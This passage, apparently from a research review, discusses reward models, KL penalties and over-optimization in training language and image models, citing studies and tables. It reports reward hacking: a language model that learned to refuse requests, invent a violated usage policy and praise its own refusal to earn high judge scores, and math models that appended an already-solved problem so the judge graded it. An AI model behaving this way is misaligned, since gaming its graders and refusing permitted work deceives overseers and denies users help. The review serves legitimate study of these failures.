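where KL measures how far the trained model has moved and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution multiplies the reference probability of each output by exp(score/β), then rescales the results to add up to one.

Unlike the quantilizer's cap, this doesn't limit how much more likely a single output can become. If the reference is the plus category and the score is the log odds, 2x, the solution is a bell curve centred at 1 + 2/β. The centre is 3 when β = 1, similar to what the quantilizer picks, but 21 when β = 0.1, far beyond any real member.

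*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) similarly reports that, in practice, image models learned to exploit shortcuts in their reward, for example by simplifying the composition and leaving out the background. A KL penalty slowed this, but models trained with and without the penalty showed similar faults when they reached similar rewards.

Other researchers penalize departures from real data. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, describes a method that reverses the KL term to penalize the model for failing to produce what is in the data. The survey calls such anchoring critical for preventing reward hacking (exploiting errors in the reward) in large-scale training, citing over a million hours of computation and 10,000 human evaluations. However, the reversed penalty is small for additions. A model that follows the data 99% of the time and produces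 something entirely unlike it the other 1% incurs a penalty of only about 0.01. The survey also covers a method closer to a novelty check, based on the idea that exploitation often occurs where the reward model is uncertain.

### What "generative reward model" means

A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers during training, usually after learning from people's choices between pairs of answers. It is the clearest current example of a learned concept whose high-scoring instances another system searches for intensively. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats reward model failures as a form of distribution shift, because training pushes the language model towards answers that the preference data cover poorly.

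*Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives a typical example of what researchers call over-optimization. The reward came from checklists of criteria. On medical questions, the training score and a separate, more trusted "gold" score rose together at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training score kept climbing to 72%.

Several papers report that "generative" reward models generalize better than "discriminative" ones, but this is not direct evidence for full descriptions, because both kinds are discriminative learners in the terms used for classifiers. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definitions. A discriminative reward model reads an answer and outputs a number, while a generative one reads a question and two answers, then writes "A" or "B" to indicate the better answer. The generative model therefore still models the label given the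 input, p(y|x). *GRAM* also shows that a common variation on the generative training loss equals the usual discriminative loss plus an extra term.

GRAM, their own model, comes a little closer to a description. Before learning any preferences, it practises writing pairs of answers to questions, with no indication of which is better. These are the accuracies for models with 8 billion parameters:

| Reward model | Familiar kind of data | RewardBench (unfamiliar) | HHH-Alignment (unfamiliar) |
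|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | 69.3% | 74.1% | 76.0% |
| Generative | 66.8% | 80.0% | 80.3% |
| GRAM | 70.4% | 85.1% | 85.4% |

Having the model write a verdict instead of a number helped on unfamiliar data, and first training it on answers helped further. In a separate test on judging summaries, accuracy rose from 67.4% when the data for this first stage contained no summaries to 74.7% when it contained only summaries. Modelling the inputs therefore seems to help here, but GRAM learns what answers look like in general before it learns to choose between them. In the CivilComments experiments by Li and colleagues, learning the text first and the label afterwards did not help under distribution shift.

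Wang and colleagues also used each reward model to pick the best of up to 244 answers, and checked the picks with another learned model. For the other reward models, quality began to fall once there were more than about 50 answers to choose from. GRAM largely avoided this decline, which is encouraging, but choosing among 244 answers is a weaker search than thousands of training steps.

### A reward made of probabilities

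Another kind of reward model looks much more like a generative learner. An implicit reward model scores an answer by how much more probable it is under a trained language model than under a reference model:

reward = β log [π(answer|question) / π_ref(answer|question)]

If π were the true distribution of good answers and π_ref the true distribution of all answers, the ratio π(x)/π_ref(x) would be p(x|good)/p(x). By Bayes' rule, this equals p(good|x), the probability that answer x is good, divided by p(good), the fraction of all answers that are good.

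Implicit reward models learn from the same preference pairs and the same loss as explicit ones, which compute the score from the network's internal features. The loss requires only that the preferred answer score higher than the other. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can satisfy this loss without learning a full description of a right answer. In one experiment, models were trained to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a graph once and return to the start. The implicit model told right answers from wrong ones 99.3% of the time, slightly better than the explicit model, but it never produced a correct route when asked to generate one.

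They then compared the two kinds on other data, averaging over six language models:

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Similar maths | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths in a different form | 98.8% | 51.5% |
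| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit models did badly when the wording changed, but they did as well as the explicit models or better when the subject changed. In a simpler test, the models learned to prefer answers that agreed with a statement. When those answers were paraphrased, the implicit models were right about 2% of the time, while the explicit models were always right.

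Razin and colleagues attribute this to how training changes probabilities. Raising the probability of particular words can lower the probability of other words that would fit in the same place, even if they mean the same thing. An explicit model works from internal features that already represent meaning, so it gives paraphrases similar scores. Density models of photographs had a similar problem when they worked from pixels. Razin and colleagues don't have a full explanation for why the implicit models did better on new subjects.

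These models are structured as generative learners but trained as discriminative ones. Their failure on paraphrases is a reason to be cautious about rewards based on word probabilities, but it doesn't show what would happen if a system modelled good answers rather than learning to tell them from bad ones.

### Judges under heavy optimization

Researchers have also asked whether a judge gives a safer reward when it reasons in writing before its verdict. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained small judges of creative writing to imitate a larger gold judge. They used the small judges to train language models, then checked the models' stories with the gold judge. The judges that reasoned first agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of stories. But in seven of eight comparisons, the models trained with judges that answered immediately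 wrote better stories, according to the gold judge.

In one comparison, the writer trained by an immediate judge reached a rating of 961 on a chess-like scale. The writer trained by a reasoning judge peaked at 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 of a writer whose reasoning judge had received no special training. So a judge's accuracy on ordinary stories poorly predicted how well it worked for training a writer. The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, which confounds the comparison. The gold judge also answers immediately, so it may share quirks with the judges that did better. A smaller follow-up with a different gold judge was inconclusive.

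Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, seem to find the opposite. Language models trained with their immediate judges showed ordinary over-optimization, while those trained with their reasoning judges scored very well with the gold judge. The difference may come from how the judges were trained. Liu, Yu and colleagues first taught their reasoning judges to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, and found this step essential, whereas Raychev and colleagues trained theirs only on whether their verdicts were right.

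However, the high scores did not reflect good answers. A language model trained this way had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and add an assessment praising its own refusal. The gold judge gave high scores to these responses, and so did a different judge on a public benchmark, where a model with 8 billion parameters beat a much stronger commercial model about 90% of the time at creative writing.

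*ScalePRM* (2025) describes a cruder trick in mathematics. Language models ended their answers with an unrelated problem that they had already solved. The judge graded that problem instead and gave full marks, while accuracy on the actual test fell to nearly zero.
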